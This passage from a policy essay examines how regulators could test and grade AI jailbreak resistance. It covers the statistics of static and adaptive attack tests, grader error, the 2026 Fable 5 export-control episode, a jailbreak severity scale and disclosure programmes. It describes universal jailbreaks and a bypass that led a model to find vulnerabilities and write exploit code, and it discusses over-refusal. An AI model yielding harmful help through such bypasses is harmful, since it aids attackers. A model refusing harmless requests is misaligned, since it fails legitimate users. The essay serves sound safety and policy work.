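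Passing means much less, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the study, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely. Both uses are sensible, but a binding rule would have to define "reasonable" and "readily discoverable". The 75% cut-off could define "reliably", although an attacker who needs one particular answer may be satisfied with a jailbreak that works on half the requests.

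### What a test with no successes can prove

Two models in the FAR.AI study had no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants. This does not mean that none exist. Suppose a proportion p of all variants would work. The chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

If p, the chance that a single try defeats the safeguard, is 0.3%, the chance that 1,000 tries in a row all fail is about 5%. So after 1,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence only that p is no higher than about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of tries gives this limit approximately. To bring it down to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

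The same calculation limits what testers can claim about cost. If 0.3% of variants work, an attacker who tries them at random needs 333 on average to find one. At an assumed $40 per variant, that costs about $13,300. FAR.AI's figure of over $14,000 rests on this kind of limit. It depends on the size and price of the test as well as the strength of the model, so a bigger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure. If a statute required that a model cost $100,000 to break, testers could not show that any model met the requirement with a test of this size. They would need about seven times as many variants, and all of them would have to fail.

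Many attackers would also need fewer tries than the average. With a 0.3% success rate, about a quarter would find a working variant within 100 tries, which would cost $4,000 at the assumed price, and half would find one within 231.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, but FAR.AI's were not fully independent. Its variants share building blocks, so a filter that recognises one block may stop hundreds of variants together. A thousand related failures are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones, so the true limit is somewhat above 0.3%. That limit also applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection.

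### Attackers who adapt

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the model's answers. These attacks can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, but each one requires a long search against the live model, and repeating that search across so many variants and requests was too expensive. The Minimal Standard therefore covers only static attacks.

Franco used both kinds on the same models. An uncensored AI model played the attacker, and the requests came from a list of 7,826 harmful aims.

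| Model | Fixed disguises of the request | Best adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.17% | 8.52% |
| Fable 5 | 0.04% | 5.02% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because one adaptive attempt can include many prompts while a static attempt usually includes only one. Even so, a regulator who saw only the middle column would think both models were almost unbreakable.

An attacker can learn something from every refusal. An adaptive attacker uses it to choose the next attempt and so spends more effort where the safeguard is weak, while a static attacker just moves to the next item on a list. Developers can also train a model against known attacks, so a static test mostly measures how well they have dealt with those.

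FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any domain, yet the UK AI Security Institute had found one for cyber requests in six hours. The two groups defined success differently and may have tested different versions of the safeguards, but a clean result on a static test is still compatible with a bypass that an expert can find in a working day. The security company Penligent reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and dealt with those attacks, which may partly explain FAR.AI's clean result.

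A standard should keep static tests alongside adaptive ones. In Franco's study, a single persuasive rewording with no feedback succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 7.63% of attempts, nearly as often as the best adaptive method (8.75%). The technology company Cisco compared 15 models in single exchanges and in longer conversations, and the rankings differed. Two models were more than 54 percentage points worse in the longer conversations, while three from Amazon did better. Static tests are also cheap and easy to repeat, so a regulator could use them to eliminate weak products before paying for experts.

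### Rating safeguards by expert time

The closest equivalent to a safe's rating in minutes is the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier one, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that let biological misuse requests through. The later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

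This is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but it covers just two systems in one of the best-defended domains. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 is for cyber requests, so it is not part of the same series. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by the time of the report. It also cautions that a model's willingness to answer may not reflect the real risk, because its measure does not cover whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

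Expert time is easier to understand than a dollar estimate, and it can include adaptive attacks. However, it depends heavily on the expert, and a few testers can easily share a blind spot. The sample clause in the first section gave ten experts 40 hours each and required that none succeed, so a pass means 400 hours without a success. If the chance of success were the same in every hour, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 in 400 per hour. The test would then support a claim that a bypass takes at least 133 expert hours on average, not 400. Experts learn as they go, so their chance of success probably rises over time, and the last 20 hours of a 40-hour attack may reveal more than the first 20.

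New tools can suddenly shorten the time it takes to defeat a safeguard. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a rating from January might have meant much less by March. The rule should let testers use any tool available on the day of the test, just as UL lists the tools its testers may use for each rating.

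The standard should also give testers more help than an ordinary attacker has, to make up for their limited time. People who test safes know how the safe is built. Similarly, the developer could tell AI testers which layer blocked each attempt and agree not to close their accounts. A separate, shorter trial with ordinary accounts would then show whether the developer's monitoring detects an attack and how quickly it responds.

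Independent testers should run the test that decides whether a product passes, because the developer has a stake in the result. But developers can search for jailbreaks on a scale that few outsiders could afford. OpenAI reports that it spent more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. A rule could require the developer to run such a search and share the results, so the independent testers can start from the weakest points.

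### The MLCommons benchmark and the resilience gap

FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks is useful for severe risks but doesn't cover many everyday harms. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops tests for AI systems, covers more of them with a simpler measure. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 categories ranging from violent crime to defamation. It tests eight open-weight models on each prompt, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreak methods. All the attacks were static and used a single message.

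The attack success rate is the share of the disguised prompts that produced an unsafe answer. Some models also answer undisguised prompts unsafely, so Maple and colleagues use a second measure, the resilience gap:

resilience gap = safe answers without attack − safe answers under attack

Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attack to 18.65% under attack, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average increase of about 21 points. Protection fell most in the categories where models are normally safest. For example, unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

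Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. A model may have failed to interpret the disguised request and given a harmless answer by accident. It may have detected the disguise and refused because of it, regardless of the underlying request. The automated grader may have failed to interpret some of the answers. Some of the models may also be genuinely robust. The benchmark cannot yet distinguish between these explanations, and only the last would clearly reassure a regulator. A model that fails to interpret a disguised request may be able to do so after an upgrade.

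The resilience gap would make a poor pass mark on its own. If one model's unsafe answers rise from 2% to 12% under attack and another's rise from 20% to 25%, the second has half the gap but gives more than twice as many unsafe answers under attack. A legal limit should apply to the rate under attack. The gap can then help explain a bad result by distinguishing a model that attackers have to trick from one that answers harmful questions without being tricked.

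### Who decides that an attack succeeded

Testers produce far more answers than people can read, so other AI models usually do the grading. They make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a harmful answer that the grader passes as safe, and a false alarm is a safe answer that it calls harmful. Together they change the success rate that the testers see:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

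FAR.AI checked its grader against human judgements of 600 answers. The grader's final miss rate was 23.6% and its false-alarm rate was 2.3%. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only 76.4% of them. To reach the 75% cut-off for measured success, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests. The study probably missed some jailbreaks that met its definition, as its researchers acknowledge.

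The miss rate was higher for biology, at 33%, so a perfect jailbreak would typically score about 67% and not count as universal. This may partly explain why FAR.AI found no universal biology jailbreaks in any of the four flagship models. It cannot fully explain it, because the same method found ten in the older Grok 4.3, which shows that the grader doesn't miss a third of the answers to every jailbreak. Companies have also put particular effort into biological safeguards.

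False alarms matter more when the true success rate is low. With a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, a product that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail 2.3% of the time and could not pass a 1% limit. Human experts should therefore review every answer that could decide whether a product fails. They should also read a random sample of the answers the grader passed, because reviewing only flagged answers cannot reveal harmful ones the grader missed.

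On a sample checked by humans, MLCommons' grader had a false-alarm rate of 37.9% and a miss rate of 16.4%. If those rates had applied throughout the benchmark, the grader would have marked at least 37.9% of answers unsafe, even for perfectly safe models. The reported figure was 18.65%, so the sample's error rates cannot hold for the full set of answers. The full set probably contained more plain refusals, which are easy to grade. These figures are not enough to calculate the true rate of unsafe answers, and Maple and colleagues warn readers not to treat the absolute rates as precise. The benchmark may still rank models usefully, but a company could easily challenge a fine based on it.

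Using several graders helps, but the standard then has to specify how many must agree. Franco used five AI models from different companies and counted an attempt as successful when at least four agreed. By that measure, 2.72% of the attempts on Fable 5 succeeded. The figure would have been 4.45% if one vote were enough and 0.82% if all five were required. Under a legal limit of 2%, the product would pass only if the standard required all five graders to agree that an attempt had succeeded.

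Graders must read whole answers. Franco found that roughly a fifth of the confirmed successes began with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then typically gave the attacker what he wanted. A developer should not choose the graders for its own product, and the testers who carried out an attack should not have the final say on whether it succeeded. Whether an answer is harmful and how harmful it is are separate judgements.

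### What should stay secret

A firm can prepare for a test it knows in advance, as Volkswagen did, and publishing prompts that work would also help criminals. MLCommons therefore withholds its attack prompts, its code and the details of its grader, but publishes the categories of attack, the scoring rules and the error rates. Authorised auditors can see the rest. FAR.AI likewise gave the companies an uncensored report before publication, and offers it to governments and established security researchers on request.

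If the test is binding, a company that fails must be able to see the evidence and dispute it, so the regulator must show it the prompts that defeated its safeguards. The regulator should then replace those prompts in the secret set, though they remain useful for checking that old faults have not returned. OpenAI already runs this kind of check, and tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

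Replacing prompts can make one year's test harder than the next. The regulator could detect this by running each new set of prompts on the same few older models. If those models do much worse than before, the test has become harder, and the regulator can adjust the pass mark or at least explain the change. The pass marks and definitions should always be public, because developers need to know what the law requires.

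### A matching limit on false refusals

A system that refuses every request would pass all these tests, so Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores. But neither their benchmark nor FAR.AI's Minimal Standard limits false refusals. The packaging rule has had an equivalent limit for decades in its trial with older adults.

Franco's results show why an AI rule needs one as well. Under the best adaptive attack, Fable 5 seemed considerably safer than Opus 4.8. But across the two attack methods that all three models faced, Fable 5 gave any answer to only 56.1% of attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among the adaptive attempts that got an answer, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.74% for Fable 5 and 10.13% for Opus 4.8. This is not a criticism of Fable 5, since a safeguard should refuse harmful requests, but the figures don't show whether it achieved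 its lower rate by recognising attacks or by refusing more of everything.

Even a small error rate affects many people. Suppose 100 of every million requests to a chatbot are harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. For every million requests, the filter will block 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A drafter who looked only at the 99% catch rate would miss nearly all the people the filter affects.

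Testers need at least two sets of harmless requests to check the limit on false refusals. One should be a sample of ordinary use, where false refusals ought to be very rare. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 such requests with no false refusals. The other set should contain legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse's question about a poison or a security engineer's question about a flaw in her own company's software. The limit for this set must be looser, because some of its requests look exactly like an attacker's. Practitioners in each field should write this second set, since a developer could choose easy requests.

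The rule also has to define what counts as a refusal. An older model takes over Fable 5's blocked requests, which is better than nothing but may be useless to a researcher who needs the stronger model. Testers could count the older model's answer as a refusal whenever it doesn't meet the user's need. A very long delay or a vague answer should count on the same basis.

A model can become safer without becoming less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. This is the developer's own assessment, but it suggests that a standard could feasibly limit both kinds of error.

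Testers must run the attacks and the harmless requests on the same version with the same settings. Otherwise a developer could submit a strict configuration for the attacks and a lenient one for the harmless requests, then sell a product that would fail one of the two tests. The simplest precaution is to mix the harmless requests with the attacks and send them all from the same accounts.

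## Deciding which bypasses breach the rule: the Fable 5 order and severity scores

Testing a model before release does not determine what should happen if someone later finds a bypass. In June 2026, the US government had about a day to decide this for Claude Fable 5, with no rule to apply.

### From release to suspension and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government the release date several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. On Thursday night Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

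Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that Anthropic was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within 90 minutes, but was given no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that a particular product now needs an export licence. The order covered every foreign national in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

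The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often.

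Anthropic also promised to give selected government agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let them test the safeguards before release. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research. In a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the lifting of the controls to Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks proactively.

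### The argument over one bypass

Officials believed that the bypass was dangerous and that Anthropic would not fix it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed it opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak a minor risk and refused to fix it. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico, "Export controls were a last resort after begging them for hours." A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

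The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

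Several outside researchers agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of question defenders ask every day. An open letter organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders. The letter had just over 30 signatories at first (Defense One, 2026) and soon had nearly 150 (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Stamos argued that open Chinese models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

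The technical evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But officials did not have all this evidence on the Friday. They had a warning from Amazon, which had something to lose by raising the alarm because it invests in Anthropic and hosts its models. The warning concerned a model that shares its core with one Anthropic had called dangerous, and the main reassurance came from the company selling it. Asking for a short pause was reasonable. The order is harder to defend, because officials did not explain in the letter what the fault was or what repair would satisfy the government.

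Export law was also an awkward tool, since it sorts users by nationality rather than by what they ask for. Peter Swire, a specialist in privacy and cybersecurity law, told Scientific American that the administration's real aim was to block use by everyone, including Americans. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

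### What a rule of no bypasses would require

Anthropic warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The claim holds up, because a rule of no bypasses would require a developer to ensure that no user, with any wording, ever obtained an answer that the safeguards were meant to block. No finite test can prove that, and current models fall far short of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reported in November 2026 that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries on the first model and 50 on the second.

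Every developer would therefore be in breach from the day of release, and the regulator would in effect choose which ones to punish. Someone familiar with the Fable order described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

Such a rule would also penalise caution. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique reached only into Fable 5's safety margin, where the blocked requests are probably harmless. A model with no margin would have given the same help to anyone who asked, with no bypass needed. Blocking more requests therefore gives a developer more ways to break the rule, and the easiest way to comply is to block fewer. A better rule would be based on what the user obtained, wherever the company had drawn its line.

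If nobody can make a model with the most dangerous capabilities resist its users, nobody should release it. Anthropic took a similar approach when it gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. A regulator can make that judgement before release, but the same argument does not justify recalling a model over a bypass that yields only what other products provide openly.

### The draft severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for grading bypasses soon after Fable 5 returned. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic grades each bypass on four axes.

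| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or ordinary scanners do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | One vulnerability only | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
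| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can never be lower, but it can be higher if, for example, developers cannot repair the bypass soon, the bypass becomes worse when combined with others, or a single output is dangerous by itself, such as one that reveals a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

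Adding the scores makes sense because each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. If every point stood for a threefold increase in danger, two extra points would mean a ninefold increase, as on any logarithmic scale. But a score of zero would then multiply the danger by one, not by zero, so a useless bypass could still score points for being public and easy. The draft therefore rates a bypass CJS-0 if it scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, whatever its other features.

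*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack, taken from common tutorials, is rated CJS-0.

The example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, shows how the same model behavior can receive different severity levels. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw in December 2021, when, by the draft's assumption, no other tool could, the bypass would have been severe because the attacker would have gained a way into a vast number of systems. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

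### Software flaws and the industry's version

Security teams have long graded software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an association of such teams, maintains the system. The base score covers how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base metrics describe features that stay constant over time and across users' systems. Other metrics account for current threats and a particular user's set-up.

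IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* gives that flaw a CVSS score of 10, the maximum, although a patch has existed since December 2021. A jailbreak that gets an AI to find the flaw now scores zero on the jailbreak scale. The scores differ because CVSS grades the software flaw, while the jailbreak scale grades the extra help an attacker gets from the AI. A score that falls over time is awkward in law, however, because a developer could leave a serious bypass open until rival models offered the same help, then argue that it was no longer serious. A statute should set the score on the day the developer receives the report, and let it rise but not fall until the repair is complete.

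In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to three of Anthropic's axes. A scale shared across the industry would let a regulator compare developers. But the Forum wrote this one, and its members would be among the firms graded.

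Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also draws on two newer systems from software security. EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. With SSVC, an organisation answers a short series of questions to reach a decision, such as whether to repair the flaw immediately or at the next routine update. SSVC is the better model for a statute because a legal duty has to lead to an action.

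### Testing the scale on Amazon's bypass

According to Anthropic, Amazon's bypass gave attackers nothing that other models didn't, so its capability gain would be zero and the other three axes would not matter. The administration believed it opened the full abilities of the best hacking model in existence, which would earn the top score of 4. The scale would have made clear that the two sides disagreed about capability gain, but it would not have settled the disagreement, and whoever scores that axis can decide the whole result.

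That score depends on the baseline. It makes sense to count what other products openly provide, because removing Fable 5's help with a simple vulnerability achieves little if an attacker can get the same help from GPT-5.5. But the draft refers to "existing widely available tools", and a drafter would have to say whether these include other models that users have jailbroken. In July, FAR.AI tested four models and found universal jailbreaks for two of them at modest cost. If the output of jailbroken models counted, one developer's weak safeguards would lower the duties of all the others. Worse, if the same jailbreak worked on three models, each developer could point to the other two and score its own failure as zero.

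The baseline should therefore include only help that tools give without a bypass. Open-weight models need separate treatment because attackers can use them without their safeguards. A regulator could publish a list of reference tools every three months, so nobody has to argue about the baseline during an emergency.

A grader also has to find out how hard a task the technique can unlock. Amazon's researchers obtained fairly simple vulnerabilities, but that alone doesn't show the same prompts would have failed on difficult ones. Anthropic says it found no unique Mythos-level capability behind the bypass. In general, a reporter's examples show the least that a bypass can do, so the grader should try the technique on the hardest tasks the safeguard is supposed to block.

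Secrecy lowers the discoverability score, so a developer can reduce it by binding the reporter to silence. But the secret may still leak, or someone else may find the same method. When setting repair deadlines, the grader should therefore score every bypass as if it were already public, just as testers show children how to open the bottle in the packaging test.

The draft does not say who assigns the score. Developers now usually score bypasses of their own safeguards. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers have a reason to score low, because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They add that developers dispute severity even with FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release. A firm should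 still give the first score, since it can reproduce the bypass fastest. But an independent grader should be able to change that score, and the firm should have to prove any claim that the capability gain is zero.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would give government a larger role. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI, require safeguards for each level, and place independent examiners inside the companies. The levels would apply to models rather than to individual bypasses, but the examiners could also check a company's scores. Government grading has its own risks. When the Fable order came, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over the military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but such a denial would be easier to believe if the grader had to publish its reasons.

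### From a score to a legal duty

A single bypass should not usually count as a breach of the law, but failing to repair it, report it or restrict access in time should. The table gives one way to write these duties. A legislature would need to check the deadlines against developers' repair records.

| Severity | Deadline for a fix | Duty to report | Duty to restrict or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
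| CJS-0, informational | None | None, but keep a record | None |
| CJS-1, low | 90 days | Totals every three months | None |
| CJS-2, medium | 30 days | Regulator within 7 days | Monitor for the technique until the fix |
| CJS-3, high | Temporary block in 72 hours, lasting fix in 21 days | Regulator within 72 hours | Suspend the affected function if either deadline passes |
| CJS-4, critical | Temporary block in 24 hours, lasting fix in 14 days | Regulator and other affected developers within 24 hours | Suspend the affected function until a block works; withdraw the model if the function cannot be separated |

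The reporting times for the top two levels follow the EU's rules on exploited software flaws. The 21-day limit is slightly longer than Anthropic took to train its new classifier in June. For critical bypasses, the company has promised to begin temporary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels 24 hours a day. A statute should start counting the time earlier, when the developer receives enough detail to reproduce the bypass. Otherwise a firm could postpone its deadline by delaying the confirmation.

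If this table had applied in June, it would have required no repair under Anthropic's reading of Amazon's report, and a temporary block by the next evening under the government's. Such a block was probably feasible. Fable 5 already passed its blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could have sent every request about software vulnerabilities there while the two sides examined the evidence. Security professionals would have lost some help for a while, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

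A fast repair will often block harmless requests too, as the extra false refusals after 1 July suggest. The law could allow a temporary rise in false refusals and set a second deadline for bringing them back under the limit. It should also require a fix to cover more than the original prompts, since a safeguard that blocks one technique 99% of the time may not block variations on it.

### How outside researchers report bypasses now

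These deadlines start when someone reports a jailbreak, but many researchers have nowhere to send a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only developers of frontier models with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) either excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws or had no such programme. Google argues that these problems need long-term work across disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad answer but not explain the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

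OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for successful bypasses involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the submission against criteria that the researcher cannot see. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after they are repaired. It is also unclear whether a researcher may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Keeping a bypass secret until it is repaired protects the public, because a working method could spread quickly, but permanent secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation.

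Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open, though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers about it, and publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the pressure on Anthropic after the June order, since a biological bypass is hardly less serious than a cyber one.

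Researchers also face legal risk, because attempting to obtain harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes how many researchers therefore report nothing, or tell one developer but not the others whose models share the flaw. The paper proposes a standard report form, legal wording that protects good-faith research, and a centre to pass each report to every company affected.

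Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria, keep reporting routes open all year and offer an appeal to an independent expert. An outside clearing house would later collect reports, grade them and notify all affected developers and government bodies at once. After a limited period for repairs, it would help researchers publish their findings and would pay them from a fund financed by the developers. Software security has had a similar coordinator, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that feeds reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but developers are free to ignore it.

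FAR.AI would probably gain work and influence from such a system, but the proposal would also have helped in June. Amazon's chief executive took his company's findings directly to the Treasury Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. A student who found the same bypass could not have done that. A statute could require every covered developer to accept reports and acknowledge them within a day. It could also give a safe harbour to researchers who report promptly, extract no more harmful output than they need as proof, and keep the method confidential until a fixed date. If the method yields help with weapons, the researcher might after that date publish that the bypass existed and how long the repair took, but never the prompts.

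## Writing the procedure for tightening the standard

A developer could meet every repair deadline and still sell a safeguard that is as easy to break as it was at launch, because repairs address reported bypasses while users keep looking for others. The law therefore also needs a procedure for raising the level of resistance it requires, specifying in advance who may raise it, on what evidence and how fast.

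### Can a fixed set of safeguards be complete?

The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks even in the best-defended systems. In June 2026 NIST, the US standards institute, announced a mathematical proof which, it said, implies that there will always be some way to prompt an AI system to disregard its rules. The proof comes from a journal article by one NIST scientist, Apostol Vassilev, and is not an official NIST standard.

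Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. He considers the statement that every computer program able to print a given harmful prompt is longer than n bits. This is true of infinitely many harmful prompts, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. If a checker could prove the statement for one of these prompts, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, then print the prompt. The program would need only about log₂ n bits to store n (about 20 bits if n is a million), plus a fixed amount of code. For a large n, it would be much shorter than n bits, yet it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. Because this is a contradiction, the checker can't prove the statement for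 any harmful prompt when n is large.

This limits what anyone can prove about the length of the shortest program that describes a prompt. But a filter can block the prompt without that information. A chatbot that refused every request would have no bypasses, so NIST's general conclusion needs a further assumption, such as that the system must stay useful. Vassilev extends the argument to real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the harmful ones could exist in principle, though, as he rightly says, no organisation could test them all.

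*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) is closer to the practical problem. It shows, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that filters on prompts and on outputs face serious computational barriers. Roughly, a filter that runs fast and uses little compute may be unable to recognise a disguised request that the larger model behind it can decode. Neither paper estimates how many hours a user will need to find a bypass, which is the quantity a standard can regulate.

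Drafters should base a duty to update on test results rather than on Vassilev's theorem. Otherwise a developer could cite NIST's announcement to argue that nobody could have prevented the bypass. Vassilev's advice does not support that argument. He notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a bypass, and he recommends constantly searching for new bypasses, updating continuously and preparing to recover quickly, so that finding a new bypass takes more resources than attackers have.

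### Faster repairs or stronger safeguards

Suppose a new bypass appears on average T days after each fix, and the next fix takes R days. The share of time during which the safeguard stands open is

R ÷ (T + R)

If T is 30 and R is 10, the safeguard is open a quarter of the time.

| Case | Days until a new bypass | Days to fix it | Share of time open | New bypasses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 25% | 9 |
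| Repairs twice as fast | 30 | 5 | 14% | 10 |
| Safeguard twice as hard to break | 60 | 10 | 14% | 5 |
| Both | 60 | 5 | 8% | 6 |

Halving the repair time reduces exposure exactly as much as doubling the time to break, because exposure depends only on the ratio between them. But from the starting point, repairing one day faster lowers the share by 1.9 percentage points, while making the safeguard last one day longer lowers it by only 0.6.

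The choice also depends on the harm. If a single answer gives someone a dangerous method, no repair can take it back, so five bypasses a year are better than ten, however quickly they are repaired. Fast repair helps more when misuse takes time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models novices who need more than two weeks to attempt large-scale harm. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, and the estimated risk takes three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer that responded within a month would stay below it. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, and warn that it would be too slow if a user could cause large-scale harm within days.

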